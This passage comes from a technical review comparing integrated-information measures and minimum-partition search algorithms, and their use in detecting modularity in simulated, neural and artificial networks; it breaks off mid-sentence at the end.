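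In the two-unit system, the closest model without cross-links multiplies each unit's own previous value by about 0.62. Φ_G is 0.297 bits at c = 0 and exactly the same at c = 0.9. Amari and colleagues consider Φ_G the best candidate because it removes only the influences between parts. They add that these influences are inferred from observation and may not be causal.

Φ_G is harder to compute than the other measures. For Gaussian data it equals ½ log₂(det Σ_cut / det Σ), where Σ_cut and Σ are the noise covariances of the cut and original models. (Amari and colleagues print the ratio upside down, which would make the score negative.) Nobody has a closed formula for the cut model, so the analyst has to find it numerically for every split.

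### Synergy and redundancy

The two-unit example suggests a more direct approach, which is to separate the information that the parts share from the information that only their combination provides. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, tries to do this. It divides the information that two sources, A and B, give about a target Y into redundancy R, synergy S and unique information U, which only one of the sources carries:

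I(A;Y) = R + U_A
I(B;Y) = R + U_B
I(A,B;Y) = R + U_A + U_B + S

The three quantities on the left are ordinary mutual informations, which an analyst can estimate. The right-hand sides contain four unknowns, so the equations have no unique solution. Solving them requires a definition of one unknown, usually redundancy.

Integrated synergy, written ψ (psi), is the synergistic information that the present states of the parts (A and B) provide about the next state of the whole (Y). For Gaussian data, Mediano and colleagues use the minimum mutual information definition, in which redundancy is the smaller of I(A;Y) and I(B;Y). Synergy is then the time-delayed mutual information, I(A,B;Y), minus the larger of the two. Under this definition, ψ has a closed form, is never negative, and never exceeds the time-delayed mutual information.

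Under that definition, the two-unit system has 0.28 bits of synergy and 0.46 bits of redundancy at c = 0, and 0.02 bits of synergy and 0.71 bits of redundancy at c = 0.9. These figures also explain how whole-minus-sum behaves. It equals synergy minus redundancy, plus the information that each unit gives about the whole's future beyond what it gives about its own future. This last term falls from 0.30 bits at c = 0 to 0.04 bits at c = 0.9, so redundancy exceeds the other two terms combined when the noise is strongly correlated.

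The definition has a serious flaw as a basis for measuring modularity, because it can assign redundancy and synergy to units that never interact. If two unconnected units each store their own coin flip, the pair's current state provides all 2 bits of information about its next state, and either unit alone provides 1 bit. By this definition, the units have 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. The Gaussian version has the same flaw. Two separate units that each keep 80% of their previous value and receive independent noise have a ψ of 0.737 bits, while whole-minus-sum, stochastic interaction, Φ* and Φ_G are all 0.

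In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) trace this behaviour to a definition that compares amounts of information regardless of whether the information is the same. For Gaussian data with two sources and a single-variable target, this definition agrees with three other leading definitions, which helps to explain its popularity. The agreement is not guaranteed when the target is a network's next state, which has many variables.

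Other definitions avoid the problem. Two groups independently developed one that treats the coins as unique information and gives no synergy. Mediano and colleagues list it as the definition for discrete data. The integrated synergy of two separate modules can therefore be zero or positive, depending on the definition used.

There is no agreed way to choose between definitions. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 and check them against about 20 desirable properties. The definition that handles the coins correctly satisfies 16 of these properties, more than any other, but it works only when there are two sources.

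With three or more sources, some of the properties conflict. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that no definition can satisfy three attractive conditions at once: that every component is non-negative, that independent sources have no redundancy about a target that merely copies them, and that renaming the outcomes changes nothing. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) shows a related difficulty: amounts of synergy can add up to more than the total information in the system. Suppose the third of three coins is always the XOR of the first two. Any two coins together determine the remaining one, but neither does so alone. That makes 1 bit of synergy about each coin, or 3 bits in all, but the system has only 2 bits of entropy.

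A split into two parts has only two sources, so these particular conflicts don't arise. Researchers still have to choose between definitions of synergy, and they should state which one they used in any claim about synergy in a network.

### Causal density

Causal density averages the influences between pairs of parts instead of comparing the whole with its parts. Its building block is transfer entropy, which is the amount by which knowing one part's present state improves the prediction of another part's next state, when the present state of everything else is already known. For two parts, causal density is

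½ [I(M₁;M₂′|M₂) + I(M₂;M₁′|M₁)].

The information after the vertical bar is already available to the predictor. Causal density is never negative, never exceeds the time-delayed mutual information, and has a closed form for Gaussian data.

Researchers usually calculate causal density by averaging the influences between all pairs of units, without looking for the weakest split. A modular network made of two dense groups with no links between them will therefore still have a positive score, because the influences inside each group count towards the average. To test whether the groups are separate, an analyst has to count only the influences that cross the boundary. Barrett and Seth loosely describe integrated information as a version of causal density that measures the weakest two-way link between any two halves of a system.

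This table gives the properties of all six measures and their values for the two-unit system.

| Measure | Bits at c = 0 | Bits at c = 0.9 | Can be negative | Can exceed time-delayed mutual information | Closed form for Gaussian data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum | 0.124 | −0.645 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.305 | 1.243 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Φ* | 0.212 | 0.002 | No | No | No, requires a search over β |
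| Φ_G | 0.297 | 0.297 | No | No | No, requires a search over cut models |
| Integrated synergy (minimum mutual information) | 0.278 | 0.023 | No | No | Yes |
| Causal density | 0.152 | 0.022 | No | No | Yes |

Whether a score should change with c depends on what the analyst means by "modular". The wiring is the same in both columns, so a score for wiring should stay constant, and only Φ_G does. If modules are groups whose activities carry little information about each other, the score should rise, as stochastic interaction does, but same-time mutual information is a simpler measure of this shared information. If the score is meant to measure how much the system gains from combining its parts, it should fall as the units become interchangeable, as Φ*, integrated synergy and causal density do. These results come from one very small system. In an eight-unit network that Mediano and colleagues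 tested, even Φ_G rose slightly with the shared noise.

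## Finding the weakest split without trying them all

All of the measures above except causal density score one split at a time. To be sure of finding the weakest split, an analyst has to score every candidate. A system of N units has 2^(N−1) − 1 bipartitions (splits into two parts), so each extra unit roughly doubles the work. Allowing any number of parts makes the count far larger.

| Units | Bipartitions | Bipartitions into equal halves | Partitions of any kind |
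|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 511 | 126 | 115,975 |
| 12 | 2,047 | 462 | 4,213,597 |
| 20 | 524,287 | 92,378 | about 5.2 × 10¹³ |
| 30 | 536,870,911 | 77,558,760 | about 8.5 × 10²³ |

Toker and Sommer (2019), in *Information integration in large brain networks*, put the limit for searching every bipartition at about 20 units. Considering only equal halves, as Mediano and colleagues did for their eight-unit networks, reduces the count only about sixfold at 20 units and sevenfold at 30, and the count still grows exponentially. This restriction also misses the weakest split in a network with one large module and one small one, because every equal split cuts through the large module.

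### Why the search tends to cut off one unit

A small part can't share much information with the rest of a system, because its own entropy limits the amount. Balduzzi and Tononi point out that cutting off a single element therefore typically loses less information than cutting a system in half. A search for the smallest loss will often isolate one weakly connected unit and miss the boundary between two modules.

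Dividing each split's loss by the entropy of its smaller part can stop the search from favouring splits that isolate a single unit. Suppose a network has two modules of 10 binary units, and each unit has 1 bit of entropy and is independent of the others at any one moment, so each module has 10 bits. Cutting between the modules loses 3 bits, and cutting off one particular unit loses 0.5 bits. If the search compares these losses directly, it isolates the single unit. After division, the values are 3/10 = 0.3 for the modules and 0.5/1 = 0.5 for the single unit, so the search picks the split between the modules. It then reports the undivided loss at that split, 3 bits.

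Because the search minimises the normalised loss but reports the unnormalised one, the score can jump. If the modules in this example become more strongly linked, the loss between them might rise to 4.9 bits. Its normalised value is then 0.49, so the search still splits the network between the modules, and the score is 4.9. At 5.1 bits the normalised value is 0.51, so the search cuts off the single unit instead, and the score drops to 0.5. The network is slightly more integrated, but its score is about a tenth of what it was. Mediano and colleagues, citing Barrett and Seth, warn that normalisation causes such instabilities both when a parameter changes gradually and through numerical error. An unnormalised search doesn't have this problem, since the smallest of several smoothly changing losses never jumps.

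Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, consider this normalisation inappropriate for their data because the entropy of a continuous variable can be negative. A single Gaussian unit has negative entropy when its standard deviation is below about 0.24, which is quite possible for a tanh unit, given its limited range. Dividing by a negative number reverses the comparison, so a larger loss looks better. The divisor also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying them all by 10 adds about 3.3 bits per unit to the entropy but leaves Φ_G unchanged.

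Exact Φ avoids both problems because it divides by a count of connections. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, 2025) retains this divisor. In a network of 20 units, the count in each direction is 19 for a cut that isolates one unit and 100 for a cut into halves, regardless of the scale of the activity.

Griffith (2026), in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, argues that whether to normalise depends on the question. If the aim is to measure how far a system is irreducible to any parts at all, lopsided splits count like any others and there is no reason to normalise. Finding the system's natural divisions instead means searching for a "modular" information partition, and other methods for detecting modules already exist. Someone testing a neural network for modularity usually wants to find these divisions.

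### Queyranne's algorithm

For some measures, an algorithm that Queyranne published in 1998 finds the weakest bipartition without checking them all. It requires a property called submodularity, which is a form of diminishing returns. A function f of a set of units is submodular if adding a unit u to a small set S raises f at least as much as adding u to a larger set T that contains S:

f(S with u) − f(S) ≥ f(T with u) − f(T).

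Entropy is submodular because the more units a group already contains, the better they predict the activity of a new one, and the less uncertainty the new unit adds. Mutual information between two parts is the sum of their entropies minus the entropy of the whole. The entropy of the whole is the same for every split, so mutual information is submodular too.

For mutual information, the algorithm starts with any unit and keeps adding whichever unit shares the most information with the group so far, until every unit is included. Queyranne proved that, of all the splits that separate the last two units added, the weakest is the one that cuts off the last unit alone. So either that cut is the weakest split overall, or the weakest split keeps those two units together. The algorithm records the cut as a candidate, merges the two units into one and starts again. A merged unit can contain many original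 units, so later rounds can cut off whole groups. With N units, the algorithm finishes after N − 1 rounds, and the candidate with the lowest mutual information is the weakest split.

The number of evaluations grows roughly as N³ for N units. For 20 units it is 2,679, compared with 524,287 for a full search. Hidaka and Oizumi (2017), in *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss*, ran the algorithm on 1,000 simulated variables in about 2.7 hours. They also tested it on a chain of 30 nonlinear oscillators with an adjustable link between the 20th and 21st. The algorithm cut the chain at that link more often as they weakened it.

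The algorithm is guaranteed to give an exact answer for mutual information but not for stochastic interaction or Φ_G, which are not submodular. Kitazono and colleagues tested it on both measures in simulated linear networks of 14 units, small enough to find the right answer by searching every split. For stochastic interaction, the algorithm found the weakest split every time. For Φ_G, it did so in every network with random connections and in 97% of those made of two unconnected halves. It also found the right split for both measures in all 100 random sets of 14 electrodes on a macaque's brain.

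The few errors matter for a test of modularity because they all occurred in the modular networks. The correct split there was between the two halves, where Φ_G is zero. The algorithm instead cut off a single unit. The resulting Φ_G was only slightly too high, but the split did not show that the network consisted of two separate modules.

The measured running time grew as about N^3.07 for stochastic interaction and N^4.78 for Φ_G, which requires a numerical search at every split. At 100 units, the fitted curves give 197 seconds for stochastic interaction and about 55 hours for Φ_G. Splitting a system into more than two parts takes many more evaluations, and the number grows as N⁶ for three parts. The algorithm also can't find complexes, the subsets with the highest integrated information, because that search can't be expressed as a submodular problem.

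For larger networks, Kitazono and colleagues checked their results against a Monte Carlo search, which explores splits partly at random. The search starts from a random split and proposes moving one unit to the other side. It accepts any move that lowers the integrated information. It accepts other moves with a probability that shrinks as the increase grows, which helps it leave a split that is better than similar splits but not the best overall. Six such searches run in parallel, some more likely than others to accept increases, and they regularly exchange splits.

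Queyranne's algorithm and the Monte Carlo search agreed in every trial, on networks of 50 units for stochastic interaction and 20 for Φ_G. The Monte Carlo search is more flexible because it doesn't rely on submodularity, but it is hard to know when to stop it. On 50-unit networks, it typically reached the answer within 10,000 evaluations but needed around 300,000 to meet its convergence test. Queyranne's algorithm always finished after 41,699 evaluations on networks of that size.

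These good results are for unnormalised measures. Normalisation destroys submodularity, even for mutual information. When Toker and Sommer used Queyranne's algorithm to minimise normalised Φ_G, it found the correct split in only 3 of 100 simulated networks of 14 or 16 units. It isolated a single unit in 49 of the networks, although the correct split did so in only one. An analyst who wants balanced splits therefore needs another method.

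### Clustering the correlation matrix

Toker and Sommer's own method, the spectral approximation, produces a limited list of plausible splits and computes Φ_G only for those. It works as follows:

1. Compute the correlation r between every pair of units at the same moment.
2. Turn each correlation into a connection weight, ((r + 1)/2)^β. Repeat this for 10 values of β from 1 to 10. At β = 1, an uncorrelated pair has a weight of 0.5, and at β = 10 it has a weight of only 0.001, so higher values emphasise strong correlations.
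3. For each set of weights, apply a series of thresholds and set every weight below the threshold to zero. The thresholds range from keeping all the weights to keeping only the top 1%.
4. Split each resulting network in two by spectral clustering. This method uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the weights to place strongly connected units close together, and then divides the units into two clusters.
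5. Compute normalised Φ_G for every split and choose the lowest. The reported score is the unnormalised Φ_G at that split.

Toker and Sommer chose spectral clustering because it also favours balanced parts. It approximately minimises the "normalised cut", which is the total weight crossing the split as a fraction of the total weight attached to one side, plus the same crossing weight as a fraction of the total attached to the other.

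The procedure always produces 2,189 candidates, some of which may be identical. A network of 12 units has fewer bipartitions than that, so a full search is quicker. A network of 300 units has about 10⁹⁰ bipartitions, and the method examines at most 2,189 of them. There is no proof that the candidates include the weakest split, so the evidence for the method comes from tests.

Toker and Sommer first generated 100 networks of 14 or 16 units with a loosely brain-like layout, in which each unit was a noisy oscillator coupled to others. In 95 of them, the method found the same split as a full search. It also did well when they replaced the oscillators with linear dynamics.

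The method did less well on real recordings from two macaques, each with 125 usable electrodes on the surface of the left side of the brain. The researchers grouped each monkey's electrodes into 112 overlapping sets of 14. The method found the exact split in 46 of the 112 sets for one monkey and 67 for the other, but the average errors in normalised Φ_G were only 0.0001 and 0.0002 bits.

A full search is impossible in large networks, so Toker and Sommer made networks with a known weakest split by removing every connection between two halves. They compared the method's split with the known one using the Rand index, the share of all pairs of units that both splits keep together or both separate. The index is 1 for identical splits and about 0.5 for two unrelated splits into halves. The table counts the networks in which the index exceeded 0.8.

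| Units | Good matches to the true cut, out of 40 networks |
|---|---|
| 50 | 37 |
| 100 | 39 |
| 150 | 29 |
| 200 | 21 |
| 250 | 18 |
| 300 | 10 |

The standard for a good match was fairly generous, allowing up to 33 units in a network of 300 to be on the wrong side of the split. Even so, three-quarters of the largest networks failed to meet it. The results were nearly perfect with linear dynamics, so size alone doesn't explain the decline.

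At every size, normalised Φ_G at the method's split was on average within 0.001 bits of its value at the true cut. The difference before normalisation can be much larger. If each unit contributes 2 bits of entropy, half of a 300-unit network has up to 300 bits, so a normalised difference of 0.001 could be as much as 0.3 bits of Φ_G.

### How 300 units compare with a layer

The largest of these test networks is smaller than a single layer of a small language model. The width of a transformer layer is the number of values it passes on for each token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes research models with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly connection strengths), whose widths are 336, 640 and 1,664. Even the narrowest is larger than any network on which anyone has checked the spectral method against a known cut, and the method's results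 were already getting worse within the tested range.

Queyranne's algorithm would be feasible at such widths for some measures. If the running-time curves fitted by Kitazono and colleagues still held at 1,664 units, the search would take about 13 days for stochastic interaction and over 4,000 years for Φ_G on their 2018 hardware. Faster computers would shorten both times. These figures are only rough guides, because the curves come from networks of at most 60 units.

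Another option is to use fewer, larger units. The billion-parameter model has 15 layers with 16 attention heads each, so treating each head as one unit would give 240 units. Neuroscientists often group their data in a similar way. *Integrated information theory reveals the potential role of the posterior parietal cortex* (2025) combined recordings into 12 brain regions, few enough to check all 2,047 bipartitions. Whether the result still describes the original network depends on how well the larger units represent it.

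### An accurate value at an unreliable split

In the severed networks of 200 to 300 units, the method often found a nearly correct value at the wrong split. Toker and Sommer suggest that several very different splits can have almost no integration across them. This is plausible, because their brain-like networks contain several modules by design, and cutting the connections between two halves leaves the weak boundaries inside each half. Estimates from a finite recording also contain errors, which can easily reorder splits whose true values are close.

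The same thing happened with the full set of electrodes. The method split both monkeys' brains into sensory areas at the back and association areas at the front, which makes anatomical sense. Toker and Sommer compared this split with the results of six Monte Carlo searches for each monkey, which they stopped after 10 days, before the searches had converged. For one monkey, the clustering split had lower normalised Φ_G than all six alternatives. For the other, two of the six were lower by 0.0002 bits, and those two had a Rand index of about 0.5 with each other and with the clustering split. These three splits were therefore almost equally weak but divided the electrodes in unrelated ways, which makes the anatomical boundary much less convincing for that monkey.

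This may not matter much to a researcher who only wants to compare how integrated two networks are, but it matters a great deal to one who plans to study the two parts separately or damage one to see which ability suffers. A simple precaution is to keep every candidate split whose normalised Φ_G is close to the lowest, since the method has already computed these values. If these splits group most units the same way, the boundary is probably real. Otherwise, the network may have several boundaries or none, and reporting a single split would be misleading.

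Kitazono and colleagues recommend checking a search method on small random subsets of the data, where a full search is possible, and then comparing it with a Monte Carlo search on larger subsets. These checks are useful, but success on small subsets is only weak evidence that the method works on a whole network. On the oscillators, the spectral method was right in 95% of networks with 14 or 16 units but matched the true cut in only a quarter of those with 300.

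### What clustering leaves for Φ to add

Spectral clustering is a standard way to look for modules, and the correlations determine which splits are available before the analyst computes Φ_G. In the earlier *Moving Past the Minimum Information Partition*, Toker and Sommer (2016) suggested skipping the search for the weakest split. They would instead compute Φ* across the partition that maximises Q, the wiring index used by Béna and Goodman, applied to a network of strong correlations. A modularity analysis would then find the modules, and Φ* would only measure the integration between them.

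Φ_G has a larger role in the 2019 method, where it selects among the candidate splits and supplies the final score. An experiment could test whether this improves on clustering alone. The normalised cut also gives each network a number, with almost no extra computation, so it is the obvious simpler statistic to compare with Φ_G.

Clustering can also miss modules that Φ_G would detect. For example, four units might form two separate pairs, with each unit's next value equal to 0.8 times its partner's present value plus independent noise. The correct split is between the pairs, where Φ_G is 0, and separating two partners would lose about 1.4 bits. But partners influence each other only with a delay, so any two units are uncorrelated at the same moment, and the correlation matrix doesn't show which units belong together. A full search solves this case because four units have only seven bipartitions.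 In a network with hundreds of such pairs, the splits clustering proposes would be little better than guesses.

The weight formula also misses negative correlations. It gives a weight of 1 to two units that always match and 0 to two units that are always opposite, although each pair shares the same amount of information. In a tanh network, an engineer can reverse the sign of a unit's activation and of all its incoming and outgoing weights without changing what the network computes. This leaves Φ_G the same for every split, but it can change the list of candidate splits and therefore which split the method reports. Using the absolute values of the correlations would fix this problem, and adding correlations across time steps would help with delayed influences. Each change would need to be tested separately for accuracy.

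## Do the measures track modularity in simulated networks?

In a simulation, the experimenter decides how the units connect and can check directly whether a score falls when a network becomes more modular. Mediano and colleagues made the broadest comparison, calculating all six practical measures for networks of eight units. Each unit's next value is a weighted sum of present values plus Gaussian noise, so the researchers could calculate the covariances from the weights without a recording. They scored only the 35 splits into two groups of four and took the lowest value without normalising it.

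### Six wirings of eight units

In the first test, six networks received independent noise in every unit. In the one-way ring, each unit sends its value to the next. The two-way ring has links in both directions, and the small-world network adds two long-range connections to the two-way ring. In the fully connected network, every unit receives input from all seven others. The remaining two networks use wirings that Barrett and Seth had presented as optimal for whole-minus-sum integrated information, one with connections of equal strength ("binary") and one with varied strengths ("weighted").

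| Score | Networks from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Φ_G, integrated synergy | One-way ring, weighted, two-way ring, small-world, binary, fully connected |
| Φ*, whole-minus-sum | One-way ring, weighted, binary, small-world, two-way ring, fully connected |
| Stochastic interaction, causal density | Weighted, one-way ring, binary, two-way ring, small-world, fully connected |
| Time-delayed mutual information | One-way ring, weighted, two-way ring, small-world, binary, fully connected |
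| Average same-time correlation | Weighted, binary, fully connected, small-world, two-way ring, one-way ring |

The six measures rank the networks in only three different orders, which is more agreement than one would expect from their behaviour on two units with shared noise. All six rank the fully connected network last and the one-way ring first or second.

The network with the most connections is, surprisingly, the least integrated, largely because of how the researchers made the networks comparable. They rescaled each network's weights to give it a spectral radius of 0.9. The spectral radius is the size of the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix, and it must stay below 1 for the activity to remain stable. This rescaling gives every link in the one-way ring a weight of 0.9. In the fully connected network, each node's seven inputs share that total, so each has a weight of only about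 0.13.

The effect on time-delayed mutual information is large. The one-way ring passes on all eight values nearly intact, and its present state gives 9.58 bits of information about its next state, compared with 3.89 bits for the two-way ring. In the fully connected network, only the average of the units persists for long, and the total is 1.28 bits. Φ*, Φ_G and integrated synergy can't exceed that total, so the fully connected network had very little information to integrate.

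The ranking of the networks by Φ changes with scaling. In an earlier version of the study, Mediano and colleagues note that the two optimised networks have the highest Φ at a spectral radius of 0.5, although the one-way ring has a higher Φ than both at 0.9.

The researchers also compared the rankings with a small-world index, which is high for networks that combine tight local clusters with short paths. They report a correlation of around −0.4 between this index and time-delayed mutual information, Φ_G, Φ* and integrated synergy, and conclude that structurally more complex networks integrate less information. This is weak evidence because, with only six networks, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 in size to be unlikely by chance. The published rankings also give weaker correlations than those reported in the text: −0.2 for Φ_G and integrated synergy, and roughly zero for Φ*.

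### One ring or two

None of the six networks was built from separate modules, but the one-way ring makes it easy to add that case. Redirecting two of its eight links turns it into two unconnected one-way rings of four. Each unit still has one input with a weight of 0.9, so the spectral radius does not change. The formulas then give these values:

| Quantity | One ring of eight (bits) | Two rings of four (bits) |
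|---|---|---|
| Time-delayed mutual information | 9.58 | 9.58 |
| Whole-minus-sum | 2.40 | 0 |
| Stochastic interaction | 2.40 | 0 |
| Φ* | 2.40 | 0 |
| Φ_G | 2.05 | 0 |
| Causal density between the halves | 1.20 | 0 |
| Integrated synergy (minimum mutual information) | 4.79 | 4.79 |

The weakest balanced split of the single ring cuts two links, each carrying 1.20 bits. In the network of separate rings, a split between the rings cuts no links. Five of the six measures differ between the two networks, but time-delayed mutual information and the average correlation do not (units are uncorrelated at any one moment in both networks). Φ_G can therefore detect a division that time-delayed mutual information misses, even though the two ranked the six wirings identically.

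Integrated synergy fails the test because it has the same value for one ring as for two. Either half of the units gives 4.79 bits about the next state of the whole, whether or not any link crosses between the halves, and subtracting that from 9.58 leaves 4.79. The same flaw made two unrelated coins look synergistic. The alternative definition that handles the coins correctly also fails, since it gives zero for both networks because no unit combines inputs from two sources.

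### Random networks and the researchers' verdict

Mediano and colleagues then generated random networks in which each possible connection exists with a fixed probability, the density. They averaged 50 networks at every combination of density and noise correlation, again with a spectral radius of 0.9. Every measure except Φ_G was highest at an intermediate density and fell beyond it, as extra connections made each connection weaker. Φ_G rose markedly with density. These results are averages, and the arrangement of the connections can matter more than their number. For example, the one-way ring has only 8 of the 56 possible connections but the highest Φ_G of the six wirings.

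The measures split differently as noise correlation rose, with whole-minus-sum, integrated synergy and causal density falling while stochastic interaction and Φ* rose. But Φ* had fallen with noise correlation in both the two-unit system and the weighted eight-unit network, so the direction of its response evidently depends on the wiring.

The researchers favour Φ*, integrated synergy and causal density. On the smaller systems, these three measures generally rose with coupling strength and fell as shared noise made the units more alike. On random networks, they peaked at an intermediate average correlation. Φ_G peaked there too, but the researchers say it mostly reflects coupling. They think stochastic interaction depends largely on noise correlation, and they consider whole-minus-sum erratic.

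They wanted, however, to measure dynamical complexity, a balance between units acting together and units acting independently. Such a measure should be low at both extremes, but a modularity score has to tell them apart, so the measures rank differently for that purpose. Φ_G's sensitivity to coupling becomes an advantage, and integrated synergy's failure to separate one ring from two becomes a clear weakness.

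### Rewiring a network of 100 oscillators

Toker and Sommer studied larger networks and found what looks like the opposite of the negative correlation with the small-world index. They started from a regular ring of 100 oscillators, connected only to near neighbours, with an average of six connections each. They then redirected connections to randomly chosen oscillators with probability p, so that the ring becomes a random network as p rises to 1. They generated 50 networks at each of 19 values of p, 950 in all. Every network had the same number of connections and the same coupling strength, 0.25. They used the spectral approximation to find the split and took the unnormalised Φ_G at that split as the score.

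Φ_G correlated positively with the wiring's global efficiency (0.91) and negatively with Q, the index of wiring modularity (−0.90). Global efficiency is the average, over all pairs of units, of one divided by the number of links on the shortest path between them. Both Φ_G and efficiency levelled off at a p of about 0.4.

These relationships are strong across many networks and are in the direction that a test of modularity requires. But rewiring raises efficiency and lowers Q at the same time, so the experiment can't show which of them matters. And the networks with the highest Q were nearly regular rings, which have no distinct modules. If each oscillator in a regular ring connects to its three nearest neighbours on either side, cutting the ring into two arcs of 50 severs only 12 of the 300 connections. That explains why Q is high and Φ_G is low. But there are 50 equally good ways to make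 such a cut, and none follows a natural boundary. Φ_G was therefore tracking how easily a network can be divided, and being easy to divide is necessary for modularity but not sufficient.

### Can the measures detect a severed network?

Toker and Sommer (2016) tested this more directly. They simulated 15 random networks of 12 units and cut each one in all 462 ways that split it into two groups of six. They generated 20 recordings from each intact network and each cut version. A measure counted as detecting a cut if its values were significantly higher for the intact network than for the cut one.

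Causal density detected the most cuts. The other two measures were Φ* and a regression-based version of whole-minus-sum, each evaluated across the weakest bipartition, the partition with the highest Q, and the atomic partition, which treats every unit as a separate part. Both measures detected cuts reliably in networks that scored high when intact, but often missed them in networks that scored low. The same pattern appeared in 100 more networks, where accuracy approached 100% for the most integrated networks.

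Surprisingly, searching for the weakest bipartition gave no overall advantage, even though the task was to detect a bipartition. The regression-based measure did better with the other two partitions, and Φ* did about as well with the atomic partition as with the weakest bipartition. If a network starts with almost no measurable integration, that integration can't drop much. The time lag of 10 steps probably made such networks more common, because influence fades with every step in a stable linear network.

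Toker and Sommer also used the 100 networks to test whether the measures agree. They compared causal density, Φ* and the regression-based measure, computing the last two across both the atomic and highest-Q partitions. All ten pairs correlated significantly. In the first 15 networks, where they could also search for the weakest bipartition, only four of 21 pairs had correlated significantly.

The significant correlations varied widely in strength, though. The highest, 0.96, was between Φ* and the regression-based measure when both used the atomic partition. Φ* across the highest-Q partition correlated at only 0.24 with causal density, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. The two versions of Φ*, which differ only in the partition used, correlated at 0.67. Some of the agreement may reflect how predictable each network was overall, since all of these scores tend to be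 low when present activity is a poor predictor of future activity.

### Why these findings are compatible

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the two studies handled coupling strength. In the eight-unit comparison, the small-world network is the two-way ring with two long-range connections added, and it has a lower Φ_G than the ring. In the 100-oscillator experiment, long-range connections raised Φ_G. Mediano and colleagues rescaled the weights after adding connections, which weakened every existing link. Toker and Sommer moved connections without adding any and kept the coupling fixed. Their procedure comes closer to isolating the effect of the arrangement, but the two studies also differed in network size, dynamics and choice of split.

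The small-world index and Q also measure different things. A network must have both tight clusters and short paths to score high on the small-world index, but it can have a high Q even if its paths are long. For example, a regular ring of 100 oscillators has a high Q but is not small-world. The two findings are therefore compatible, because a measure can correlate negatively with one index and not the other.

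Agreement also depends on whether one compares ranks or values. Φ_G and integrated synergy rank the six wirings identically, but their values respond differently when noise correlation changes in the two-unit system. The published rankings therefore can't establish that two measures will agree on how a network changes during training.

### What else can lower a score

A low score doesn't establish that a network is modular, because weak coupling can also produce one. In a one-way ring of eight units whose links all have weight w, both Φ* and whole-minus-sum equal −log₂(1 − w²). The score falls from 2.40 bits at w = 0.9 to 0.42 at 0.5 and 0.06 at 0.2, although the wiring stays the same and has no natural division into modules.

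A ring with a boundary might have six links with a weight of 0.9 and two links, joining its halves, with a weight of 0.2. Φ* at that boundary is 0.17 bits, almost three times the value for the weakest of these uniform rings. Ranking the two rings by Φ* would therefore wrongly rate the one with a boundary as more unified.

Dividing Φ* by the time-delayed mutual information corrects this error. The uniform ring then integrates 25% of its information at any weight, because two of its eight links cross the split, while the ring with two weak links integrates about 4%. This step takes almost no extra computation, since calculating Φ* already requires the time-delayed mutual information.

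Dividing Φ* by the time-delayed mutual information does not correct for redundancy. In the two-unit system, both Φ* and this ratio are close to zero when the noise is strongly correlated. A high correlation between the units may mean that they have become near copies, but two unconnected modules that receive the same input would also have a high correlation and a low Φ*. Φ_G can distinguish these cases in principle, because it stays positive for the connected pair and is zero for unconnected units that only share noise.

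*Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (Liardi, Sas and colleagues, 2025) examined redundancy using two randomly moving particles joined by a spring. Stiffening the spring raised whole-minus-sum at lags of up to about five steps, but at longer lags the more weakly coupled pair scored higher. If the link is completely rigid, the two positions are fully redundant and the synergy is zero, so a perfectly unified pair gets the score one might have expected from two separate particles.

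The researchers also simulated an intervention that first sets the particles' positions at random. In the undisturbed system, stronger coupling lowered synergy as a share of the total information, but after the intervention it raised that share, at least over short lags. The interaction had also been producing synergy in the undisturbed system, but the correlation between the positions had masked it. Artificial networks are well suited to this kind of check because a programmer can set their activations directly.

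Synchrony is an extreme form of the same problem. Mediano and colleagues simulated eight communities of 32 oscillators, with connections of strength 0.6 inside communities and 0.4 between them. They kept this wiring fixed and varied a parameter that controls how the oscillators move together. Their revised Φ, which corrects whole-minus-sum for double-counted redundancy, appeared only near the transition between synchronised and disordered activity. The same modular wiring could therefore score high or low. The score was low even when every oscillator moved in step, which is the most uniform behaviour the network can produce.

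### Later comparisons

Studies since the eight-unit comparison have done little to settle which measure to use. *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* (2019) compared exact Φ (version 3.0) with measures that take less computation, using random networks of three to six threshold units. With zero-Φ networks and simple circular ones excluded, Φ* was a moderately good guide to exact Φ in these very small networks, with a rank correlation of 0.698 with the highest exact Φ each network reached. A measure of how varied the network's states were did equally well, at 0.703, although it doesn't involve splitting the network.

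*Complexity as Causal Information Integration* (2020) added another candidate measure and compared it with stochastic interaction and Φ_G. In *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024) calculated four measures, three of them from versions 3.0 and 4.0 of the theory, for simulated agents learning to avoid walls. Higher integration was associated with better prediction by the agent's internal model. The association was weak in some cases and strengthened with the size of the model. The study tested whether integration accompanies success, so it leaves open whether the measures can find modules.

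The theory's own versions of Φ also give conflicting results. Griffith compared several of them on pairs of binary units, using only information about the past. If each unit copies the other, the 2008, 2014 and 2023 versions all give the pair a score of 2. Griffith's synergy measure gives zero, and so does the 2025 version, which gives zero for every deterministic system. If one unit computes AND and the other OR, the 2023 version gives zero and the synergy measure gives 0.75, so these two measures rank the pairs in opposite orders.

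Griffith traces this to a difference over what "irreducible" means. Two units that copy each other are irreducible in space, because predicting either unit's next state requires knowing the other's current state, but they are reducible as information, because each supplies a separate piece and nothing combines them. The one-way ring is a network of noisy copies, so whether it should rank near the top of the eight-unit networks depends on which meaning one adopts. The spatial meaning seems more useful for finding modules, since a group of units that constantly copies its state to another group is not separate from it.

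## Choices that change the answer when the data are activations

To compute Φ from a trained network's activations, an analyst has to decide what counts as a unit, how long a time step lasts and where the randomness comes from. Some of these decisions can change Φ from positive to zero, or from zero to positive, even though the network stays the same.

### Units and coordinates

The two-unit system with shared noise shows how much depends on the choice of units. Replace the activities x₁ and x₂ with their scaled sum u and difference v, which amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees:

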